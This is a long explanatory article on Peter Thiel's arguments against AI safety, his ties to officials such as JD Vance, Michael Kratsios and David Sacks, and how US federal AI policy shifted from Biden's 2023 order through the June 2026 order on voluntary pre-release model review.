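# Peter Thiel's network and the turn against AI safety in US policy

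## What does Peter Thiel say about AI safety, and which officials are tied to Thiel?

AI safety is work and policy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, such as criminals using a chatbot to plan an attack or people losing control of a system more capable than they are. In the United States, it became federal policy mainly through an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, and his administration then treated safety rules as an obstacle to growth. This shift is the anti-safety turn, which its supporters call pro-innovation. Several officials who took part in it, including Vice President JD Vance, had earlier ties to Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. Thiel argues that fear of AI is more dangerous than AI itself.

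Biden's order mainly required developers to report information, and they did not need a licence to train or release a model. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some power over private industry. Companies training the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department what they were building, how they protected the finished model against theft, and what their own safety tests had found. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was probably above what any model had used by then. The threshold was lower for models trained mostly on biological sequences.

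The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up soon afterwards, did the technical work of writing guidance on testing and running its own tests. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it and its British counterpart examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, looking among other things at whether the models could help with cyberattacks or dangerous biology. This pre-release testing, in which a government or outside body examines a powerful model before the public can use it, was voluntary, and the institute had no power to block a launch. All of this is far from the world government that Thiel thinks AI safety leads to. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

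### From stagnation to the Antichrist

Thiel used to fund the people he now attacks. According to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, he was an early funder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and spoke at the first effective altruism summit in 2013. The institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, has since funded much AI safety work.

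His present argument goes roughly like this:

1. Technology has stagnated almost everywhere.
2. AI is the main exception.
3. Fear of catastrophe makes people demand "peace and safety".
4. Only a world government could meet that demand.
5. Such a government would be worse than the risk it guards against.

Thiel has been making the claim about stagnation for about fifteen years. New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025) quotes the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat reminding Thiel of his old *National Review* essay, "The End of the Future", which argued that the modern world was changing far less than people supposed and that digital life had been a smaller breakthrough than they had hoped. *EA as Antichrist*, an effective altruist's reconstruction of Thiel's views, quotes a long passage in which he gives the example of travel speeds, which rose for centuries,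 from sailing ships to railways to jets, and then fell when Concorde retired in 2003.

Thiel thinks slow progress is dangerous, for a reason he takes from René Girard, the French thinker he studied under at Stanford. Girard's central idea is that people want things because other people want them. If that is right, rivalry has no natural end, and the peaceful way to ease it is to keep making more. In *Apocalypse Now*, a Hoover Institution interview from October 2024, Thiel predicted that a society without growth would become nastier and more autocratic, because people would be fighting over a pie that never got bigger. He granted that new technologies are dangerous, but said it is "even more dangerous not to do them".

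A lot therefore depends on AI, but Thiel is oddly lukewarm about it. He told Douthat in June 2025 that without AI "there's just nothing going on", but he also put it on the scale of the internet in the late 1990s and doubted that it would be enough to end the stagnation. If AI is another internet, slowing it down to avoid extinction looks absurd. But someone who expects AI to outdo people at nearly everything could accept Thiel's whole account of stagnation and still think a few years' delay was a small loss.

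The religious part of Thiel's argument is about the Antichrist. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who takes Christ's place and rules before the end of the world. Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson both wrote fiction about such a ruler early in the last century. Thiel complains that neither could explain why everyone submits, since the Antichrist gives hypnotic speeches and people hand over their souls. He thinks this has been easy to explain since 1945, because people now have weapons that could end the world, and a leader who talks about Armageddon all the time can offer to save them from it. Thiel takes this leader's slogan from 1 Thessalonians 5:3 in the New Testament, where people say "peace and safety" just before destruction arrives.

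Thiel argues that AI safety would require a world government, because a dangerous technology banned in one country can be built in another. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The paper argues that surviving an invention that let small groups destroy civilisation would require very effective policing and global governance. Thiel says that applying this to AI would mean watching every keystroke everywhere. A world state would also have no rival. He compares it to an East Germany with nowhere to escape to, and wonders what its tax rates would be.

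This part of the argument needs the most defending. Bostrom's paper says only what would be necessary if such an invention came along. Yudkowsky does want an international agreement to halt advanced AI, so Thiel's description fits him fairly well, but it fits Biden's reporting rule badly. Thiel's better evidence is that the US Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in practice set rules for much of the world, because other countries defer to them. These examples show how a national safety rule can spread without a treaty, but the rules also spread without the world government that the argument was supposed to establish.

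### From Miami to Nashville

Thiel was fairly mild about AI safety in Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology*, an interview that the economist Tyler Cowen recorded with him in Miami in February 2024. He said fears about AI "deserve to be taken seriously", but he wanted to add a totalitarian world state to the usual list of existential risks (dangers that could end humanity or permanently cripple it). He found it at least as scary as the others. As evidence, he cited the aftermath of September 11, 2001, when he had expected chaotic terrorism all over the world but instead saw the Patriot Act and close tracking of everyone's money. He also worried that AI rewards enormous scale, and said he had been asking for years why, if cryptocurrency is libertarian, nobody calls AI communist.

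By the autumn of 2025, Thiel was criticizing people who propose limits on technology more harshly than he had eighteen months earlier, when he said only that they had left something off their list. He gave four lectures on the Antichrist at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco. Tickets were $200 and phones were banned, but recordings leaked. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that he described the Antichrist of this century as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Dawn, citing the *Washington Post*'s account of the recordings, reports that he argued that people who propose limits on technology threaten to destroy the United States and bring on global totalitarian rule.

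Thiel gave his San Francisco audience no formula for responding to it and asked them to think for themselves. He said the United States is both the most likely home of a one-world state and the most likely centre of resistance to one, and he described tax treaties, sanctions and financial surveillance as parts of an "Antichrist-like system" that already exists. His remarks don't imply any particular AI policy, let alone what to do with a testing institute, though a listener could conclude from them that Washington should stay out of AI.

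At the Aspen Ideas Festival on June 30, 2026, Thiel accused Pope Leo XIV of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent", Walters (2026) reported for CNN in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*. The audience laughed, according to the National Catholic Reporter. The pope had recently published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal teaching) on AI. Thiel argued that it could slow only the American side of the race, because American policymakers might listen to it and Chinese leaders would not. He had similarly suggested in Miami that effective altruists were doing what the Chinese Communist Party wants by trying to stop large language models.

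This argument is easier to accept than the one about the Antichrist, because it requires no theology and no world state. The two arguments are also hard to reconcile. If nobody can make Beijing follow AI rules, then no government is close to being able to enforce them on everyone, and if one were close, China's refusal to listen to the pope would hardly matter. Thiel could reply that one danger comes sooner than the other, but the two call for different remedies. A verified treaty with China would largely address the worry about racing, but it is exactly what Thiel warns against in his lectures.

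Thiel spoke in Nashville on four Monday evenings that autumn, for about six hours in all. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) draws on recordings of the September 28 and October 5 talks that *Politico* obtained. Thiel said that AI is unpopular and that Barack Obama and the pope were both using this to make themselves popular. He also said that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". But leaders within the industry were also urging caution. That same month, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down deliberately, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed the call.

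### Whom the description fits

The most common objection is that Thiel's description of the Antichrist closely resembles anyone who might regulate him. Lichtenberg (2026) made this objection at length in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, after Thiel and Sam Wolfe published an essay in the religious journal *First Things* that pictured the Antichrist as a kindly technocrat, fluent in ethics and global coordination. Palantir sells surveillance and data tools to governments and does better with light oversight, and Thiel has stakes in many AI companies. Michaelson had already concluded from the San Francisco talks that Thiel's Antichrist is whoever opposes people like Thiel. When the lectures reached Rome in March, Fortune (2026) reported that the Italian bishops' newspaper *Avvenire* thought the label would fit anyone who puts limits on progress. Douthat asked Thiel directly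 whether Palantir's software would be useful to an Antichrist who needs to watch everybody.

Thiel's argument could serve his interests and still be right. The dates don't settle whether self-interest motivated it, because he was complaining about stagnation years before anyone proposed to regulate AI, but he already had Palantir by then. Lichtenberg doesn't think the theology is insincere. His more damaging criticism is that it makes ordinary questions hard to discuss. Whether a given safety test is worthwhile could be answered either way, but it becomes very hard to ask once the people proposing the test are said to be serving the Antichrist, even unwittingly.

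Joe Lonsdale, who founded Palantir with Thiel, is more sympathetic. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale treats the lectures as a way to make secular people notice that their default answer to every global risk is global governance. That seems a fair account of what is useful in the lectures. Thiel's scriptural argument is weaker. *EA as Antichrist* points out that the verse about peace and safety is usually read as a warning against complacency, when people assume all is well and disaster surprises them. On that reading, the verse applies to people who dismiss the danger at least as well as to those who warn of it.

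Thiel still worries about technology. He told the Hoover Institution that people should worry about both Armageddon and the Antichrist, and more about the Antichrist only because nobody else does. He also talked of the world sleepwalking into war over Taiwan. He told Cowen that if AI turns out to favour the United States and China cannot match it, Beijing might decide that it has to invade Taiwan in the next year or two rather than wait a decade. An accelerationist, someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible with few restrictions, would not usually volunteer that rapid progress in AI could lead to such a catastrophe.

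### The officials

Thiel's network here means people who worked for him, founded or ran companies with him, or had his financial backing for their careers or campaigns. The officials who dealt with AI after January 2025 differ a good deal in which of these ties they have.

Vance has nearly all of these ties to Thiel. He first heard Thiel speak at Yale Law School in 2011, and described the talk in *How I Joined the Resistance*, a 2020 essay in The Lamp about becoming a Catholic. Thiel told the students that they were competing for ever more prestigious jobs that would make them miserable. He also said that Silicon Valley was putting too much effort into software and phones and too little into biology, energy and transport. He thought the two problems were connected, because elites would not be fighting so hard over a few top positions if technology were really making people richer. Vance calls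 the talk the most significant moment of his time at Yale. He began planning a career outside the law. Thiel was also openly Christian, which upset Vance's assumption that clever people were atheists and led him to read Girard.

Thiel has greatly influenced Vance's life. Vance writes in the essay that he learned from Thiel that technology has stagnated and that rivalry has taken the place of progress, and Thiel's argument about AI begins with these ideas. But Vance doesn't mention AI, world government or the dangers of safety rules in his account of Thiel's Yale talk.

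Vance worked at Mithril Capital, an investment firm Thiel co-founded, and then for Rise of the Rest, a fund for start-ups in the American heartland that was not Thiel's. When Vance launched his own firm, Narya Capital, Thiel backed it, as did Marc Andreessen and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. In early 2021 Thiel took Vance to Mar-a-Lago to meet Trump, whom Vance had once harshly criticised. Thiel then gave $15 million to a super PAC supporting Vance's 2022 run for the Senate in Ohio. A super PAC can spend without limit as long as it does not coordinate with the candidate. Vance was a long shot and probably would not have reached the Senate that year without the money. He has called Thiel "a good friend". In the San Francisco lectures, Thiel worried that Vance was "too close to the Pope" and hoped the two would quarrel more.

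Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has a close and well-documented tie to Thiel. He was chief of staff at Thiel Capital, Thiel's investment office, before he joined the first Trump White House in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer. Thiel had given money to Trump's 2016 campaign and helped run the transition, which probably helps explain the move. By 2025, eight years after leaving Thiel Capital, Kratsios had also been the government's chief technology officer, held a senior post at the Pentagon and worked as an executive at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers.

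David Sacks, whom Trump picked in December 2024 to oversee policy on AI and cryptocurrency, has the oldest ties to Thiel. Sacks edited *The Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper that Thiel had founded. The two wrote *The Diversity Myth* (1995), an attack on multiculturalism at Stanford, and Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal when Thiel ran the company. They are friends and near equals. Sacks made his own fortune and has his own venture firm, and unlike Vance, he didn't need Thiel to launch his career.

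Ties to Thiel do not guarantee agreement with him about AI safety. Musk, who led Trump's cost-cutting drive in the first months of 2025, has long had business ties to Thiel. His company X.com merged with Thiel's in 2000 to form what became PayPal, and the board soon replaced Musk with Thiel as chief executive. Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, invested in SpaceX in 2008, when it badly needed money. But Musk has warned about AI for years, and in September 2026 he endorsed the kind of slowdown Thiel was lecturing against that month.

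Other people involved in AI policy have no comparable known tie to Thiel. Sriram Krishnan, whom Trump named senior White House adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz, a rival venture firm, after jobs at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter. Howard Lutnick ran the Wall Street firm Cantor Fitzgerald for decades before he became head of the Commerce Department, which housed the AI Safety Institute.

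## What did JD Vance say in Paris, and what has Vance said before and since?

Three weeks after becoming vice president, Vance went to the AI Action Summit in Paris and gave the new administration's first full account of its views on AI. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. The speech lasted about fifteen minutes, and the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) contains no mention of Thiel, world government or the Antichrist. Vance's case against safety rules was mostly about competition. He argued that big companies would use the rules against small ones, and that countries too worried about risk would miss an industrial revolution.

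### The third summit

Britain hosted the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and called it the AI Safety Summit. The United States and China both signed a declaration there that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. South Korea hosted the second in May 2024. France hosted the third with India and dropped "safety" from the title, so the series was already moving away from the subject before Vance arrived. The American delegation came without technical staff from the AI Safety Institute, who were best placed to discuss testing with their foreign counterparts.

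Vance made four points in Paris on February 11, 2025. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and other countries' first choice of partner. The administration would oppose excessive regulation, which he said could kill the industry just as it was taking off. American AI would be free of ideological bias and would not become a censorship tool. AI would help workers by making them more productive rather than replacing them.

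The third point took up a good deal of the speech. Vance recalled image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man, and he attacked the European Union's Digital Services Act for making companies police what officials consider misinformation. These complaints are about speech and have little to do with whether a model can help someone build a weapon. But rules on either subject are often called AI safety, and Vance moved between the two without saying so.

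Vance's argument about incumbents, the companies already ahead in a market, was more directly about safety. He said these companies were very often the ones demanding the most aggressive regulation. When one of them asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He was warning of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to burden their rivals more than themselves. He promised not to "snuff out" start-ups and graduate students, and to keep a level playing field for large and small developers.

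The best-known line of the speech came in a passage about energy. Vance had just complained that many of America's friends were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said, adding that power plants and chip factories would win it. He was partly scolding Europe for its energy policy. The line is still a poor argument against safety testing, since a country can build power stations and test models in the same year, and usually different people do the two jobs.

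At the end, Vance conceded that choosing opportunity did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", but he said that "focus matters". He didn't say which concerns he would keep. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. Trump had already revoked Biden's rule requiring the largest developers to report how they guarded their models, and Vance offered no replacement.

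### The declaration

Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement, Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters. More than 60 nations signed it, according to the Associated Press (2025), pledging among other things to make AI more widely accessible. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reports that China, India and France signed, while Britain and the United States did not.

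The refusal to sign the declaration shouldn't be read as a vote against safety. The British government, which had started the summit series, also declined, complaining that the text was vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI a few months before, thought Vance's closing concession was in some respects stronger than the leaked draft of the declaration, because Vance at least acknowledged a real problem.

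The refusal gave China an easy diplomatic success. Gregory Allen, who runs AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NPR that it was reasonable to worry about overregulation, but that abandoning safety and security altogether could give China a chance to lead on them (Shivaram, 2025). Vance had told his Paris audience that partnering with authoritarian governments never pays off in the long run, but he gave those who wanted help with testing less reason to turn to Washington.

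### Who would the rules have burdened?

Vance's claim about incumbents can be checked against the rules that existed or were on offer when he spoke.

Biden's reporting rule fits it badly. Only a handful of very rich companies could afford to train a model large enough to fall under the rule. Almost no start-ups or graduate students would have had to report, though a university group working on an unusually large biology model might have. The rule might have reached more companies as computing got cheaper, but that would have been a reason to raise the threshold.

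European law fits Vance's argument better. He named two European laws, the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, which governs personal data. He said the GDPR left small firms with endless compliance costs and that some companies had blocked European users. Neither law is an AI safety law. The EU's AI Act, which he didn't name, would have been a better example because it puts duties on companies of all sizes that sell AI for sensitive uses such as hiring. But its rules on catastrophic risk apply only to the largest models.

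Vance had a real example of an AI company asking for regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, and licensing rules that a big company can live with may put a small one out of business. But in 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans from developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed the bill, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed. Their opposition is some evidence against the idea that large companies want safety rules in order to hold back rivals.

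Business groups were also pleased with the speech. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a much-needed change after two summits focused on safety. The Chamber represents very large companies as well as small ones, so its approval makes it hard to see the speech as a blow against incumbents.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, liked the speech for a different reason. Its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for favouring "permissionless innovation" over the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe. This is a better case against safety rules than the one about incumbents, because it doesn't depend on anybody's motives. It works well for technologies whose mistakes are small and easy to correct. People who worry about catastrophe from AI think some of its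 mistakes will be large and hard to correct, and Vance didn't address that disagreement in Paris.

Brundage's *Emergency blog post*, written at the airport on the way home, was more sympathetic to Vance than one might expect from someone who works on AI risk. He welcomed Vance's remarks about protecting models and chips from theft, which he thought could win support from both parties because it is less ideological than safety. He shared the worry about regulatory capture, and said he had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously. He inferred that Vance might accept very light rules aimed only at the most extreme risks.

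But Brundage had two replies to the argument about incumbents. He said large technology companies are not the only ones warning of serious near-term risks, and he pointed to an international scientific report on those risks that seemed well protected from industry influence. He also noted that company leaders kept raising the alarm under this administration, though they had little to gain from it. The second reply is not decisive, since a company might hope to outlast one administration. The first is harder to answer, because if independent scientists give the same warning, a company's selfish reasons for repeating it are little evidence about whether it is true.

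Brundage's other doubt was about jobs. He had helped build a team that worked on the question, and he wrote that nobody had a plan to make sure AI would assist workers rather than replace them.

### From the Senate to the vice presidency

Well before Paris, Vance suspected that companies used talk of existential risk as a lobbying tactic. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, days before Trump chose him as running mate, he said that the heads of large technology companies often warned Congress of terrible dangers and asked for rules as fast as possible. He worried that rules written under that pressure would help those companies and not consumers.

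That year he also praised Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden and was suing Amazon and Meta, as one of the few people in that administration doing a good job. As a senator, Vance seemed to want to stop a few companies from dominating AI both by breaking them up and by keeping the government from writing rules they might exploit. In Paris he still opposed such rules but didn't mention antitrust.

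In March 2025 Vance told a Washington summit hosted by Andreessen Horowitz, "We shouldn't be afraid of artificial intelligence", according to Nextgov's *‘We shouldn’t be afraid of artificial intelligence,’ Vance advises US workers* (2025). Many people expected the techno-optimists in Trump's coalition to fall out with the populists, and Vance called himself a proud member of both tribes. He reconciled the two by blaming cheap labour. He argued that companies that can hire cheaply abroad, or hire immigrants at home, have less reason to invest in machines that make American workers more productive, so restricting both would be good for technology and for wages. This assumes that companies will still need workers once they have the machines.

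He was less certain two months later, when Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome for the *New York Times*. Vance still expected AI to change jobs more than it destroyed them, and gave the example of bank tellers, whose jobs survived the cash machine. But he worried about teenagers forming attachments to chatbots, and said the Church was equipped to give moral leadership on AI and the American government was not. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans could then end up under the power of Chinese AI.

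This answer differs from his argument in Paris, where he suggested that people who call for safety rules may be acting out of self-interest. With Douthat, he conceded that a pause might be desirable and doubted only whether one country could manage it alone.

In June 2025 Vance said he could "go both ways" on preemption, a federal measure that would block states from making their own AI laws. The issue divided his allies. Populists wanted states to be free to protect children and artists, while much of the technology industry wanted a single national standard.

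That autumn Vance told Newsmax that AI was "still in many cases very dumb", and that Americans would probably both benefit and suffer as it developed. The Daily Beast's *JD Vance Slams ChatGPT’s ‘Weird Porn’ Venture* also reports that he attacked Altman's decision to let ChatGPT write erotica. The remark about suffering was a small retreat from his speech in Paris, where he had said flatly that AI would never replace human beings.

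### Popes and weapons

By 2026 Vance was talking much more about what AI might do to people. When Pope Leo XIV published his encyclical on AI in May, Vance praised its warnings, according to NBC News' *Vance calls Pope Leo’s AI warnings ‘profound’*. He was also speaking as a Catholic about to publish a religious book, and his praise did not commit him to any policy. But it put him in public disagreement with Thiel, who attacked the encyclical in Aspen a month later.

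The same week, Vance told graduates of the Air Force Academy to use technology "but never submit to it", and said that humans, not machines, must make decisions over life and death. This is a limit on military use of AI, and a fairly strict one if he meant it literally. He also said Americans were understandably worried about jobs.

Vance still had no plan for those jobs. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026), a profile published in June, found it unclear how his views would turn into policy. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told the magazine he was not surprised, since no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on work. Brundage had made much the same complaint sixteen months earlier.

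### Frankenstein

Vance talked about AI repeatedly in September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. On September 14 he told reporters it felt "a little bit weird" that so many leading AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and compared it to a Trojan horse. He didn't name the companies or explain what he thought they wanted, as IANS noted in *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He also said that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly", and that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on the rules so that they would last. Trump, by contrast, had written in a post that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as quoted in Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026).

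Vance then went on the *All-In* podcast, which David Sacks co-hosts, and dropped the charge of bad faith, at least against Amodei. He said people who knew Amodei had told him that the fear was earnest and not about regulatory capture. He now complained that the industry's leaders say they have built Frankenstein and then propose "a one-world governance structure" to deal with it. He told them, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop", as reported in Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026).

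The phrase about one-world governance is the closest Vance has come in public to Thiel's argument about AI. It also poorly describes what Amodei had asked for. According to Sunil, Amodei had asked for a slower pace, to give companies and governments time to find and reduce the dangers.

Many people who fear AI would be delighted if the companies stopped, but the companies usually answer that if one of them stopped alone, the others would continue, so they want a rule that binds everyone. Vance had made the same argument to Douthat about China. He seems to accept it as a reason for a country to keep going, but not as a reason for a company to ask for such a rule.

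He also had a more practical complaint, that Anthropic's newest models were very good at hacking and companies that needed tools to defend against such hacking could not get access to them. This is a fair point about who should get a dangerous model first. But a model that finds holes in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, and deciding who may have it requires testing what it can do.

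Vance also used religious language about AI that month. When Bryce Crawford, a Christian podcaster, asked him about the end times, Vance said he would not be shocked if the Antichrist were already walking among us. He also described "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). His example was a burial ceremony for a retired AI model. He called the use of AI for marriage advice "kind of satanic". Thiel looks for the Antichrist among people who want to restrain technology, whereas Vance was uneasy about the people building it and some of the people using it.

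At the end of September, after a White House meeting with technology leaders, Vance complained of "doomerism" and said, without giving a reason, that a machine takeover like the one in the *Terminator* films was "just not gonna happen". He said careless companies could instead build products that hurt people, and he called hacking the most obvious harmful use of the leading models so far. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports that he wanted to rely first on competition and on existing product liability law, which lets people harmed by a faulty product sue its maker.

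Liability gives a company a good reason to be careful when the likely damage is less than it could pay for. It works less well for a disaster that would bankrupt the company, or for an attack by a criminal nobody can trace. Vance didn't rule out going further. He said regulations "can actually make us safer" if the people writing them are careful and deliberate, and that the government could build on the older methods if they failed.

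## What did the administration do, and did the turn last?

Trump had already dismantled Biden's AI policy when Vance spoke in Paris. Three days after revoking Biden's order, he signed a replacement called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The 2024 Republican platform, quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), had promised the repeal. The new order required agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and suspend or rescind whatever impeded American dominance in AI. It also gave Sacks, Kratsios and the national security adviser 180 days to write a plan.

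After the replacement, developers no longer had to report their own test results, but the government's voluntary testing continued. Platformer's May 2026 column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* slightly overstates the change when it says the replacement "effectively ended safety testing requirements".

### The institute and the plan

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025. He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the office had no power to limit anyone. CAISI kept its predecessor's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Lutnick still wanted it to look for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.

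The AI Action Plan followed on July 23. According to *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025), Sacks and Krishnan produced it. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio signed it. The administration launched it at a live podcast co-hosted by Sacks's show, *All-In*, with Vance and Kratsios among the guests. Most of the plan's 90-odd recommendations were about building data centres, exporting American technology and loosening rules. It also proposed removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk.

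The plan supported safety work more than the Paris speech would suggest. It acknowledged that nobody understands the inner workings of the most capable models very well, and it proposed government research on how to interpret and control them. It called for CAISI to work with developers to test such models for national security risks. It also called for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, which would make it harder to build a pathogen with a chatbot's help. But the plan did not require AI developers to submit models for testing or report test results.

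On the same day, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government that did put conditions on companies. The Energy Department later made compliance with the resulting principles a condition of its contracts (Tillipman 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*). The administration was therefore willing to set rules for models, at least those it was paying for, and its first rules addressed political bias.

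### Sacks's case against the doomers

Sacks was the administration's main spokesman on AI for its first year, and he made a more detailed case against AI safety than Vance had in Paris. In August 2025 he wrote that doomer predictions had failed. Doomers had assumed that one model would start improving itself and leave all the others behind, he said, but several companies' models were close in performance and kept overtaking each other. He thought this competition was a healthy check on any one company's power.

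This was fair evidence against one prediction. It was much less relevant to misuse, since five companies with models good at hacking are not obviously safer than one. Sacks also said little about what would happen if the models kept improving together.

His other argument was about motives. He wrote of a "doomer industrial complex", and in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about being both hopeful about AI and afraid of it.

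Dario Amodei replied in a public statement a week later. He said Anthropic had praised much of the Action Plan and would prefer a single federal standard to fifty state ones. He also said that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would gain nothing from harming them. His strongest point is that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A company trying to burden small rivals would be unlikely to back a law that mostly spares them. Anthropic could still benefit in subtler ways, such as by gaining a reputation as the responsible company.

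Kratsios objected mainly to international bodies governing AI. He told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any attempt by such bodies to take central control of AI, and he has complained that global governance efforts "maintain a general atmosphere of fear".

### Fifty state laws

There was no federal safety law to repeal, so the administration and its allies targeted state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed.

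Trump then acted alone, signing an order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their broadband money. The order also required the Commerce Department to list the most "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. Colorado's and California's laws were the most likely targets, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. Sacks and Kratsios were to draft a bill for Congress.

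A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so preemption depended on courts, Congress or states backing down. In March 2026 the administration published a "National Policy Framework" recommending a single federal approach. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the framework among the steps leading up to that June's order. Officials also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop safety bills. By May, Platformer thought preemption was even less likely to get through Congress than before. The White House was also inconsistent. According to Semafor, it had privately given OpenAI its approval to seek regulation at the state level.

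### Mythos

Sacks stepped down in late March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. A week or two later Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations.

The government's reaction was confused. The Pentagon had been trying to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not agree to "all lawful use" of its models. Some officials were therefore phasing Anthropic's models out of government while others were trying to get agencies access to Mythos. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for security flaws in Microsoft's products. When Anthropic wanted to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, the White House objected on security grounds.

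Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what such a model could do to banks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive to his concerns. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving CAISI early access to models. By then CAISI, which Lutnick had belittled eleven months earlier, had completed more than 40 assessments.

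Officials also drafted an executive order that would let developers volunteer powerful models for government review up to 90 days before release. The draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licences, and *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes it as roughly the mildest serious response possible. Anthropic and OpenAI both favoured voluntary vetting, according to Fortune (2026).

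Trump was due to sign on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks had called Trump that morning, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken to him in the previous day or so. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American companies down and let China take the lead. Semafor reports that the objectors found allies at the National Economic Council and among the vice president's staff.

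Sacks helped kill the order, but Trump was probably already leaning against it. In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), one source said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation", and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

The objection to the 90 days was reasonable. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but granted that a three-month wait is a real disadvantage in a fast race and that CAISI might not have the staff to keep up. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein worried most that without an agreed process the government would still intervene, but through back channels and on terms it made up each time.

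Trump also faced pressure in the opposite direction from within his coalition. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other MAGA figures had asked him to make testing mandatory.

### The June order

Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed a revised order. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* (2026) credits Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, with reviving it despite Sacks's resistance. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks still secured the shorter 30-day window, kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, and limited it to advanced models.

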